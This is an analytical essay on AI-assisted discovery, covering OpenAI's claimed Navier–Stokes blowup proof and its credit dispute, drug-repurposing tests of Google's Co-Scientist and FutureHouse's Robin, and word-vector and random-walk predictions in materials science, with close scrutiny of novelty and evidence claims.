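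### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The official problem has four versions, labeled A to D. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. C and D allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

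OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced proofs of C and D by an internal system, with a formal version in Lean. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University then wrote a two-part exposition. On 27 November, their paper *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) gave their own self-contained proof, so the result no longer depends on OpenAI's text.

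It does not settle what happens when no force acts, which many mathematicians regard as the real question. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced on 20 November that blowup can happen in that case too. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported the next day that the two had not yet released the numerical calculation their paper depends on.

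OpenAI's construction starts with a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit. On its own, this flow doesn't satisfy the equations, and the mismatch also becomes infinite. The mismatch therefore can't be treated as the outside force, which must be smooth.

In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, Lei and Ren (2026) explain that the proof removes the mismatch by adding very fine ripples, which they call pulses, to the vortex. A ripple's velocity averages to zero, but the square of its velocity does not, so ripples can move momentum without creating an average current. The right ripples supply the momentum that the vortex lacks. The vortex amplifies each ripple by shearing it, and then viscosity damps it, which confines the ripple to a short time and a small region. Further rounds of correction shrink the remaining mismatch until it is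 smooth even at the moment of blowup.

Several of these ideas are decades old. Lifschitz and Hameiri, and separately Friedlander and Vishik, studied how a flow carries and distorts short waves. Leibovich and Stewartson found a condition under which a vortex is unstable. Convex integration, a technique that De Lellis and Székelyhidi developed for fluid equations, relies on using ripples to produce a chosen average stress.

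The remaining problem was how to combine these ideas. In OpenAI's proof, the ripples have to obey the dynamics of the vortex, which restricts the directions in which they can move momentum. The vortex must therefore be designed to lack only momentum that its own ripples can supply. Lei and Ren kept this idea and a way of stopping changes to one part of the vortex from affecting the others, but replaced much of the rest of the proof. This is transfer, but between more closely related areas than number theory and plane geometry, since all of these techniques belong to the mathematics of fluids.

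### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a related result about twelve hours before OpenAI did. They proved blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The people involved disagree about whether OpenAI benefited from the pair's unpublished work, and about how much both teams owe to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain.

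Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa build a flow out of infinitely many layers, each finer than the last. Tao (2026) explains that the coarser layers amplify the finer ones, which take over just before blowup. The finer layers barely affect the coarser ones. By 2023 this construction had produced blowup in the Euler equations, but with a force that was not smooth. Buckmaster and Alpöge made the force smooth, with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea.

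Early press reports said that OpenAI also relied on the two men's work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on it, and quotes Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calling the two men the heroes of the story. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, wrote that OpenAI's method was similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

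Lei and Ren's later comparison suggests that this overstates the similarity. Both constructions use a flow to amplify fine ripples. In the layered approach, the fine layers hardly affect the coarse ones, whereas OpenAI's vortex satisfies the equations only because of the momentum the ripples give back to it. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strongest claim to credit is therefore for the strategy of looking for blowup with the help of a force. They had shown it was promising when few others were pursuing it, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. However, the official problem also mentions the force, and OpenAI had assigned separate groups of agents to the different versions of the problem.

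The complaint about unpublished work is partly about data, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had put drafts into Codex and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. OpenAI at first denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later ruled out any influence, including through training, from the prompts Buckmaster had given Codex over the previous two months. That period includes August, when the pair made their breakthrough on the Euler equations, but not the slower work of the previous year.

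The complaint is also about a rumour. OpenAI says it began on 1 September after hearing that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and later realised that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. Even a vague rumour is valuable as a hint in Gowers's sense, because a team that hears it learns that a solution is within reach. OpenAI says it tried all the open Millennium problems and turned its resources to Navier–Stokes only after its agents had solved a version of the Euler problem, which is consistent with its having learned no more than the rumour.

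### Who did what at OpenAI

OpenAI has described its staff's decisions in more detail than its agents' reasoning. About 100 agents took some 50 hours to show that blowup can occur in the Euler equations without any force. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising target, moved agents from other problems to it and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights, and passed these to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

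Staff and Codex therefore shared the recognising, with staff choosing the problem and Codex selecting the ideas to share. The agents completed the proof, and Lean verified it. An agent presumably also proposed combining the vortex with the ripples, but OpenAI's report gives the number of messages the agents exchanged, 2.7 million, and not their contents. *Rewritten Chain of Thought*, OpenAI's summary of its model's work on unit distances, at least describes how number fields came up. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, points out that the only author named on the Navier–Stokes paper is "OPENAI". Readers therefore cannot tell where the strategy came from or what the company's own researchers added.

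The amount of computing also matters when comparing breadth with patience. If 10,000 agents had run for all 88 hours, they would have done about a century of continuous work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, compared with a reported $1,000 for the unit distance conjecture. A search on that scale can test many poor proposals, so we can infer little from its success about how good a typical proposal was.

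### Errors in OpenAI's other proofs

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers containing 377 claimed proofs across mathematics, theoretical computer science and mathematical physics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by 9 October OpenAI had withdrawn three algebraic geometry papers because of a misplaced minus sign. It also reports that Mihalis Dafermos of Princeton, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, found several papers in that field too vague to count as proofs, so he could not point to a specific mistake in them.

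Three of the 722 papers, about 0.4%, had been withdrawn. That figure is not an error rate, because the papers had been out for three days and mathematicians expected checking them to take months or years. One algebraic topologist complained that the field didn't have the resources to correct the record.

OpenAI said it had formal proofs in Lean for about 42% of the papers, leaving more than 400 without one. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in code, but a person still has to check that the code means what the paper claims. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation that maintains Lean's main library, said some of the formal statements appeared to be weaker than the papers' claims or to cover only part of them. This is less of a concern for the Riemann proof, because the library already contained a standard statement of the hypothesis to compare it with.

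The collection also contained very good work. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* reports that Terence Tao called one result, on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics found new ideas in a paper on tilings that was needlessly hard to read. Daniel Litt suggested treating the whole release as something like raw data. By then, models could propose connections and write arguments for them far faster than specialists could decide which ones deserved attention.

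## Existing drugs matched to new diseases

Drug repurposing means finding a new use for an existing drug. It suits a system that connects fields because the relevant knowledge is usually split between specialists. Pharmacologists know which proteins a drug blocks, while disease specialists know which proteins matter in their disease. A cancer researcher has little reason to read about the liver or the eye. Swanson's match of fish oil with Raynaud's also joined knowledge from separate fields.

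An approved drug has already passed safety tests in people, so if it works against a new disease, it can reach patients sooner than a new molecule could. In one test, Google gave its AI co-scientist 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which form 78,200 possible pairs.

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how long good matches can go unnoticed. The cancer drug dabrafenib blocks a protein called BRAF, an action pharmacologists had described well by 2010. Researchers took another ten years to discover that the drug can protect hearing, and they found this by screening compounds rather than by reasoning from BRAF. For ketamine as an antidepressant, the delay was 22 years. These examples show that such connections exist, but they are all successes picked out afterwards. For each one there may have been dozens of equally plausible matches that would have failed,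 so the examples can't be used to estimate how often a plausible match works.

### How Google's system proposes and ranks ideas

Google first described the co-scientist in February 2025. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, give the peer-reviewed account, which Nature published in May. The system consists of several agents built on Google's model Gemini, each with its own role:

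1. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor agent divides up the work.
2. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by staging debates between imagined scientists.
3. A reflection agent reviews the hypotheses and uses web search to catch ideas that look new but are implausible.
4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time. Each win or loss changes a hypothesis's Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess.
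5. An evolution agent rewrites the better hypotheses, and a meta-review agent passes on lessons from the wins and losses.
6. The cycle repeats. The scientist can add ideas or criticism at any point.

Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses that Co-Scientist produced late in a run had higher Elo ratings than the early ones. This shows that the system increasingly produced ideas that a language model prefers, but those ideas may not be true. When human experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 problems, Co-Scientist had the best average rank, but at 2.36 it was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected if all four were equally good. Only laboratory tests could show whether the top-ranked ideas were any good.

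### The leukaemia candidates

Google's first test concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five drugs to test from the 30 highest-ranked candidates, favouring those that act on several processes involved in relapse and resistance to treatment.

Three of the five drugs, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited the leukaemia cells. The usual measure of potency is the IC50, the concentration that produces half of a drug's maximum inhibition, so a lower IC50 means a more potent drug. Binimetinib, an approved treatment for melanoma, had an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. Its IC50 was much higher in TK6, a control line of non-cancerous blood cells.

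These three drugs already had some supporting laboratory evidence, so finding them was closer to retrieval than to discovery. One of them, cerivastatin, also lacks the main advantage of a repurposed drug, because Bayer withdrew it in 2001 after patients died from muscle damage.

In a second, more demanding test, the team asked for candidates that had never been repurposed for this leukaemia and had no preclinical evidence. They gave the system no expert feedback or extra data. Experts reviewed the list and chose nanvuranlat, leflunomide and KIRA6 for laboratory testing. The first two had little effect. KIRA6 inhibited every cell line tested, but by very different amounts.

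| Cell line | Type | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Non-cancerous control | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap in sensitivity between KG-1a and the control. But NOMO-1 was barely more sensitive than the control, and the other two leukaemia lines were much less sensitive, so a dose strong enough to stop those cancers would also harm the healthy control cells. The team suggests that KIRA6 works best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells, which is possible, but the evidence comes mainly from one cell line.

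The link was a short ABC chain. KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress, and other researchers had already studied IRE1α in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist's own review noted this and rated the idea's novelty as moderate, which the team takes as a sign of good calibration. The review was more accurate than the team's own caption, which describes KIRA6 as "completely novel". KIRA6 is a laboratory compound, not an approved medicine. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) makes this distinction by describing the candidates as existing medicines and other compounds, whereas Google's use of "repurposing" obscures it.

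The team also tested seven combinations of drugs. In MOLM-13 cells the drugs mostly reinforced each other, while in KG-1a cells they reinforced each other in some combinations and interfered in others. The case for using AI is stronger for combinations than for single drugs, because testing every combination soon becomes impossible. A list of 2,300 drugs contains about 2.6 million pairs and two billion triples. Seven combinations are too few to show how well the system searches so many possibilities.

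The experts' contribution is hard to separate from the system's. Gottweis and colleagues say that scientists guided Co-Scientist and decided which experiments to run. They do not report a comparison with drugs that the oncologists had picked without the system, or with drugs drawn at random from the same list. Many drugs, especially cancer drugs, kill cells in vitro, meaning in laboratory vessels rather than in a living body. Three successes out of five may therefore reflect good suggestions from the system, good choices by the oncologists or an easy test. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on how strongly to word claims about AI in science, would allow only the claim that the system generated candidates "that received in vitro support in expert-guided settings". That wording seems right for the leukaemia work.

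### The liver fibrosis candidates

The study of liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue after long-term injury, did compare the AI's suggestions with a human choice. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Stanford with Google staff. The team asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter how active genes are without changing the DNA sequence. It suggested blocking three kinds of protein involved in these changes: histone deacetylases, DNMT1 and BRD4.

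The team tested drugs on tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human stem cells. The cells that make collagen, the main material of scars, also made a fluorescent protein, so the team could measure scarring by the amount of light. They added each drug along with TGFβ, a protein that triggers scarring, and counted cells to check whether the drug was toxic. For comparison, some tissue received neither TGFβ nor a drug, some received TGFβ alone, and some received drugs the team already knew could prevent scarring. The study covered 25 drugs in total.

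Two of the three suggestions worked. Vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks histone deacetylases, prevented the scarring without harming the cells, as did three drugs that block BRD4. The DNMT1 drug did not prevent scarring and was toxic. TGFβ had also changed how DNA was packaged around certain genes, and vorinostat reduced the number of affected genes by 91%.

Gary Peltz, one of the senior scientists, had chosen two other epigenomic targets after reading the literature. Neither worked, while two of the system's three did. With so few targets, chance could explain the difference. If the two successful targets had fallen at random among the five, both would have been among the system's three 30% of the time. The comparison also involved only one scientist, who was an author of the study rather than an independent competitor.

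The comparison may also favour the system because its three targets were apparently selected twice, first by Co-Scientist's ranking and then by experts, while Peltz's two were selected by human judgement alone. According to Gottweis and colleagues, experts picked the three hypotheses from the top of the ranking. *AI co-scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery*, a newsletter summary, reports that they picked from 15.

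A more serious objection is that the connection was not new. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, reports that researchers had already studied the proposed drugs for this purpose. Guan and colleagues concede much of this. They write that nobody had considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they also cite experiments in which it made the cells responsible for scarring less active and reduced fibrosis in rodents. They call this evidence very limited, but the researchers who tested the drug on rodents with liver fibrosis had surely considered it as a treatment, so a published article had already connected A with C, in the terms used for Swanson's work.

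The prompt had also narrowed the search. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* quotes the team as saying it gave the system a single prompt, which would rule out steering it towards the result through a long conversation. But that prompt told the system to look at epigenomic mechanisms. Vorinostat is an approved drug that acts on such a mechanism, so the system did not have to choose among all 2,300 drugs or all the processes in a scarred liver.

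Gottweis and colleagues nevertheless present vorinostat as an unexpected connection between cancer and liver disease. It does connect the two fields, but earlier researchers had already made that link. The new study added a test in human tissue and detailed measurements of how the drug changes the cells, using several methods the system recommended. This work is useful, and it may matter more to patients than who had the idea first.

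Co-Scientist may present an idea as new when somebody has already proposed it, or has tried it and failed. It relies on open-access articles, so it can miss an earlier paper behind a paywall, and it has little access to negative results because few scientists publish them.

### How genetic elements spread between bacteria

In a third test, researchers at Imperial College London used a question they had already answered through experiments, though they had not yet published the answer. They had been studying a family of genetic elements that can carry antibiotic resistance, and the question was why closely related elements turn up in very different species of bacteria. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that the team chose this question because checking a new hypothesis might have taken years.

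The elements build their own protective shell but need a tail, which they take from viruses that infect bacteria. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that the elements can use tails from many viruses and so reach many hosts. The system produced this hypothesis in two days, and it matched the unpublished finding.

The result is better evidence of reasoning than the liver study because the answer had not been published, although the premises had. The same team had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements take tails from viruses, and the team gave that paper to the system. The researchers then thought that an element could take a tail only from a virus infecting the same cell. They later found that elements can also pick up loose tails outside cells. The system may have reached the right answer partly by ignoring this assumed restriction, which had held the researchers back.

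José Penadés, one of the Imperial researchers, has said that everything was already published, but in separate pieces that the system put together. That is almost Swanson's definition of undiscovered public knowledge, and Penadés had no obvious reason to play down the achievement, since he helped produce both the biology and the Nature paper. The result therefore seems to be a real inference. But it is a poor example of connecting separate fields, because the pieces came from the study of bacteria and their viruses, and a crucial one came from the laboratory that asked the question.

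The people who wrote the question also knew that it had a good answer and which facts were relevant. In Gowers's terms, they supplied hints, even without revealing the solution. Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the Imperial team's years is also misleading, because the team spent much of that time on experiments that established the answer. Co-Scientist produced a guess that would have needed the same experiments if the team had not already done them.

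### Robin and ripasudil

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin to cover more of the process. Robin proposes hypotheses and experiments, people do the laboratory work, and Robin analyses the results and proposes again. Ghareeb and colleagues first used it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness that damages the centre of the retina, and gave it only the name of the disease.

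Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause macular degeneration, each with a way to test drugs against it. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to find a drug that makes the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells, swallow more debris from the light-sensing cells next to it. This process, called phagocytosis, works less well in people with the disease.

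After reviewing about 400 more papers, Robin suggested 30 candidates and ranked them in another tournament. The researchers tested the top five, one of which was a pair of drugs. They treated a standard line of human retinal cells with each candidate for an hour, added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow three hours later. Control cells received only DMSO, a drug solvent. Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, stood out.

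The team gave the data back to Robin, which proposed more drugs. The team tested ten of them, and ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, did best. Japan has approved it for glaucoma, which makes it a more practical candidate than Y-27632.

The reported size of the effect depends on who analysed the data. In the 2025 preprint, Robin's data-analysis agent found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with the control, while a human scientist analysing the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The human also subtracted background light, but that correction was too small to explain the gap. *Put the lab in the loop*, a newsletter item on the later version of the work, gives Robin's figure as 1.89-fold, close to the human's. A 75% increase is still interesting, but it is much smaller than the 7.5-fold figure that readers of the preprint saw first.

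The experiment also does not show that ripasudil is better than Y-27632. The team used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632 because it chose the highest dose it found in the literature for each drug. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would need more doses and longer treatment.

#### Was the ROCK connection new?

According to the preprint, nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, and Robin was the first to propose ROCK blockers for the disease because of their effect on phagocytosis. The second claim is narrow, since others had already suggested ROCK blockers for other eye diseases, including wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. The FutureHouse team traced Robin's first suggestion to a single paper, which showed that Y-27632 increases phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors that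 were poor at it. Other papers reported that phagocytosis declines in macular degeneration.

This completes an ABC chain, because one paper linked the drug (A) to phagocytosis (B), others linked phagocytosis to the disease (C), and Robin combined the two links. If the team's search for earlier proposals was thorough, this is the clearest inference from published premises among the drug cases. But the papers were closely related, since they all concerned the same layer of cells in the eye. An ophthalmologist who read the Y-27632 paper would not have needed knowledge of another field to think of macular degeneration.

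Ali Ghareeb, an ophthalmologist and co-author of the work, defends its novelty in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. The article explains that eye specialists already use ROCK blockers for other purposes, but that the drugs' role in phagocytosis is less well established. Ghareeb adds that wet and dry macular degeneration have different genetic risks and diverge as they progress, so a proposal for one does not automatically apply to the other. His reply is reasonable on the medical question, but the literatures being connected are still closely related.

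Eye researchers have also arrived at the same drug independently. *The human-specific RPGR isoform RPGR s14/15* proposes ripasudil for an inherited form of retinal degeneration, starting from a faulty gene that affects the internal skeleton of cells. This is a different disease, so the paper does not anticipate Robin's claim, but it suggests that researchers in the field could readily have thought of the drug themselves.

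The second round added little to the connection, because looking for an approved drug that blocks the same enzyme was an obvious next step once Y-27632 had worked. KL001, a compound that acts on the body's daily clock, was a more distant idea. The Nature version of the study also presents it as a candidate. Ghareeb's post *Robin* (2026) notes that nobody has ever used KL001 in humans, so it lacks the practical advantage of repurposing.

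#### How much people decided

FutureHouse's scientists intervened less in the choice of drugs than Google's oncologists did, at least in the first round, when FutureHouse took Robin's top five. But they had already built expert opinion into the ranking. Specialists compared pairs of Robin's proposals, and the team used their answers to write the instructions for the model that judged the tournament. On average, just over seven of that model's top ten were also in the experts' top ten.

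The experts' judgement was inconsistent. When shown the same pair again, they made the same choice only 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The model made the same choice 88% of the time, although this does not show that its choices were right. If experts choose between plausible candidates almost at random, their final selection may affect the outcome less than critics of these studies assume. Their judgement would still matter in removing bad candidates, a step that few of these comparisons would reveal.

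Robin suggested giving the cells fragments of light-sensing cells to swallow, as happens in the eye, but the team used beads because they were available. Experts also wrote detailed instructions for the data analysis. Robin turned out to have little autonomy. It called its tools in almost the same order every time, so the team rewrote it as a fixed program. It automates a sequence of steps that people designed, and a language model does the reading and judging at each step.

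FutureHouse has since toned down its claims and added evidence. In the preprint's abstract, it announced "a novel treatment". In the abstract of *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery*, the version that Nature published in May 2026, it refers instead to promising therapeutic candidates. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) report in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the new version also includes tests in primary human cells, which come directly from people. These tests strengthen the evidence because cells that have grown in laboratories for years can behave differently from those in the body.

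### Systems that mainly speed up analysis

Robin's other main finding came from a new measurement, so a literature search could not have revealed it. After Y-27632 worked, Robin recommended measuring which genes the treated cells were using. The analysis showed a threefold increase in the activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells export fats and could be a target for new drugs. It is unclear whether the drug caused the increase directly, since any treatment that makes cells swallow more might have the same effect.

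OpenScientist and Biomni, two research agents that attracted attention in 2026, do more of this second kind of work. *OpenScientist*, a March preprint that led to a paper in Nature Medicine, describes a system built on Anthropic's Claude. A scientist types a question and can attach datasets and articles. The system then runs ten rounds of research by default, using skills such as statistical analysis and literature search from a library and revising its hypotheses as it goes.

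That design could in principle produce a cross-domain connection, since the agent reads papers as well as data. But when a scientist supplies both the disease and the dataset, the most likely result is a pattern in that dataset, which can be important and new without connecting two fields.

Biomni, from Stanford University, has a similar purpose. Moran, in *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time*, explains that its developers started from the paradox that discovery is becoming slower and more expensive even as biomedical tools, papers and health records multiply. This is a practical example of Jones's burden of knowledge. *Eye on AI* (2026), from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), quotes Jure Leskovec, one of the developers, on making this knowledge usable for laboratories around the world. An assistant that lets a biologist use an unfamiliar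 database or statistical method makes it easier to work in another field, but the biologist may still be the one who sees why doing so is worthwhile.

Faster analysis could indirectly increase the number of connections that survive testing. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate immediately and at almost no cost. Biological tests are slow and expensive, and they give researchers only part of the information they want. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but the review describes the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal". Faster analysis shortens only part of that loop, because cells grow and patient trials run no faster than before.

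### From cells to patients

None of the Co-Scientist and Robin studies tested a candidate in people, whereas researchers tested fish oil in a randomised trial within three years of Swanson's proposal.

A result in cells is weak evidence that a drug will work in patients, because most of the ways it can fail don't occur in a dish. In the body, the drug may break down before it reaches the diseased tissue or damage other organs at the dose it needs, and cells around a tumour can help it resist the drug. In Robin's experiment, the retinal cells sat directly in the drug solution. Patients take ripasudil as eye drops for pressure at the front of the eye, and to treat macular degeneration, enough of it would have to reach the retina at the back. The experiment also lasted a few hours, whereas the disease develops over years.

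Even the more realistic liver tissue has no immune cells, which help to drive many liver diseases. The team also added the drugs at the same moment as the protein that triggers scarring, so the experiment tested whether they prevent scars, but patients usually arrive with scars that have built up over decades. Blocking the protein EZH2, one of Peltz's targets, had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models but failed in the human tissue. At least one of the two methods must be a poor guide to patients, and nobody yet knows which.

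Binimetinib is the most instructive case, because doctors had already given it to people with leukaemia. It was extremely potent in cell cultures, but in an earlier phase II trial it had limited effect when given alone to patients with RAS-mutated disease that had resisted or returned after extensive treatment. Gottweis and colleagues reply that Co-Scientist proposed a different use, as part of the first treatment for patients not selected by mutation. The old trial does not refute this new hypothesis. But in a later analysis in the same paper, they recommend the drug for frail, heavily treated patients, on the grounds that it avoids dangerous interactions with common antifungal medicines. That argument may be sound, but these patients resemble those in the earlier trial, where the drug had limited effect.

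Other AI-proposed drugs have gone further. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites a project that combined text mining with other data to identify the protein TNIK as a target, then took a drug against it into phase II trials, which look for early signs that a treatment works. This is probably the best clinical evidence for a target identified partly by text mining. Insilico Medicine, the company behind the project, designed a new molecule to block TNIK, so this is not a case of repurposing.

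*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that few AI drugs have entered trials, and that those that have tend to do better than traditional drugs in phase I. Phase I mainly tests safety and dosage, so success there shows that a drug is tolerable but is little evidence that the company chose the right disease. The advantage may not last into later phases. Verge Genomics's candidate for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, did not get beyond an early trial. The term "AI drugs" covers both drugs whose targets software found in the literature and molecules that software designed, so even a good success rate would not show that AI systems are good at matching drugs to diseases.

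## Materials science: predicting which ideas will be combined

The drug studies each tested a handful of matches in cells. Materials scientists have mostly scored thousands of possible matches between known compounds and useful properties without making any of the compounds. They train a program on papers published before a certain date and count how many of its predictions appear in later papers. This time-sliced test needs no lab work, so they can repeat it for many cutoff dates and properties. But it measures what scientists went on to write about, which is only loosely related to which materials work.

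### Word vectors and thermoelectric materials

For *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues trained a program called Word2vec on 1.5 million abstracts about inorganic materials. Word2vec gives each word a vector, here a list of 200 numbers, and adjusts the vectors to better predict which other words occur nearby. Words that appear in similar surroundings therefore end up with similar vectors. The program has no built-in knowledge of chemistry, yet the five materials with vectors closest to that of LiCoO₂, a common battery cathode, are all battery cathodes too.

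Chemical formulas and ordinary words have the same kind of vector, so the team could rank every compound by its closeness to "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn a temperature difference into electricity. Many high-ranking compounds had never appeared in an abstract with that word or any equivalent. One was CsAgGa₂Se₄, which tends to appear near "chalcogenide" (a compound of sulphur, selenium or tellurium), "band gap" and "optoelectronic". Those words are also close to "thermoelectric", because many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides and most need a band gap. The prediction resembles Swanson's ABC model, but with many weak intermediate links instead of one strong one. A chemist can see which words produced the prediction, but those words are not an argument that the compound will work.

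The team first compared the ranking with existing calculations of the power factor, which measures how much electrical power a material can generate from a given temperature difference. The top ten unstudied compounds had an average power factor 3.6 times that of all unstudied candidates and 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics.

For the time-sliced test, the team trained 18 sets of vectors, with cutoff years from 2001 to 2018, and took the top 50 predictions from each. On average, these compounds were eight times as likely as a random unstudied compound to appear in the thermoelectric literature within five years, but only three times as likely as a random compound with a band gap. The second comparison is fairer, since any specialist would start by looking for a band gap.

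The top five predictions from the abstracts available before 2009 had mixed fates:

- CuGaTe₂ first appeared as a thermoelectric in 2012 and is now one of the best known.
- ReS₂ and CdIn₂Te₄ took eight or nine years to appear in the literature as good candidates.
- Nobody had studied HgZnTe or SmInO₃ by 2019. The first contains mercury, which is toxic, and the second contains two expensive metals.

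ReS₂ rose sharply in the ranking in 2015, just as researchers were becoming interested in SnSe, another layered material, which had shown record performance. The vectors evidently reflect which topics interest researchers as well as chemistry.

The team searched the literature by hand for the top 150 predictions the program made from the full set of abstracts. Other researchers had already studied 48 of them as thermoelectrics, in papers the program had not seen. This is good evidence for the ranking, but it also means that almost a third of these predictions were not new.

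Training on a wider range of text did not help. The vectors improved when the team removed abstracts unrelated to inorganic materials, and vectors trained on Wikipedia, with about ten times as much text, did much worse on analogies from materials science. *Iterative Corpus Refinement for Materials Property Prediction Based on Scientific Texts* (2025) ranks catalysts by a related method, and its models also matched or beat those trained on the full collection while using fewer documents. Modern language models handle context far better than Word2vec, so this may not apply to them. Still, the thermoelectric predictions are poor evidence that breadth produces discoveries, because most of the links join neighbouring topics, such as solar cells and thermoelectrics, and many physicists already know both.

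### Adding the scientists

A discovery also needs somebody in a position to make it. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built this into the prediction by linking every paper to its authors as well as to the materials and properties it mentions. A program then takes random walks through the links:

1. It starts from a property, such as ferroelectricity, a form of electric polarisation that is useful in sensors.
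2. It picks a random paper that mentions the property.
3. It picks a material or an author from that paper.
4. It picks another paper that shares the material or author, and continues in the same way.

In Sourati and Evans's walks, a step from an author to a co-author represents a conversation, and a step from an author to a material represents experience working with it. They treated each walk as a sentence, deleted the authors' names, and trained vectors on the result, much as Tshitoyan and colleagues had done with abstracts. A property and a material end up with vectors close together if many walks connect them. Few walks do so when no scientist works on both and no chain of colleagues links the people who work on each.

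The walks were about twice as precise as the word vectors on the same 1.5 million papers, with a cutoff of 2001 and results counted up to 2018. They were 43% more precise at matching some 4,000 approved drugs with 100 diseases. The biggest gain was for Covid-19, where the program used only papers from before 2020. Between 36% and 38% of its suggested treatments and vaccines entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for a method based on text alone. Sourati and Evans call this an improvement of up to 400%, which would normally mean five times as many, but their figures show slightly less than four times as many.

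Information about the scientists accounts for only part of the improvement. Walks that moved only between materials and properties, without authors, still did much better than the word vectors. Sourati and Evans suspect that vague words in abstracts make Word2vec less accurate, and that the walks do better because they leave those words out. Including authors helped most when few papers had mentioned the property.

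For Covid-19, a prediction counted as correct if somebody thought the treatment worth a trial, whether or not it worked. Progesterone, a sex hormone, was one of the correct predictions. Two trials tested it because fewer women than men were dying and because it reduces inflammation. The program had picked out 75% of the papers from 2015 to 2019 that the trials cited, and its walks had passed through 60% of their authors. It had followed nearly the same route through the literature as the doctors, which is impressive as a forecast of their thinking but isn't evidence about whether progesterone works.

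The program also used the same links to predict who would make a discovery. Of the 50 scientists it ranked most likely to report a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material, 40% did so within a year.

### "Alien" hypotheses

In Berkeley Lab's announcement of the 2019 study, Anubhav Jain, one of its senior authors, said that the word vectors could reveal "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". But the time-sliced test counts a prediction as correct only if people do go on to study it. A five-year test that began in 1980 would have counted Swanson's fish oil idea as a mistake.

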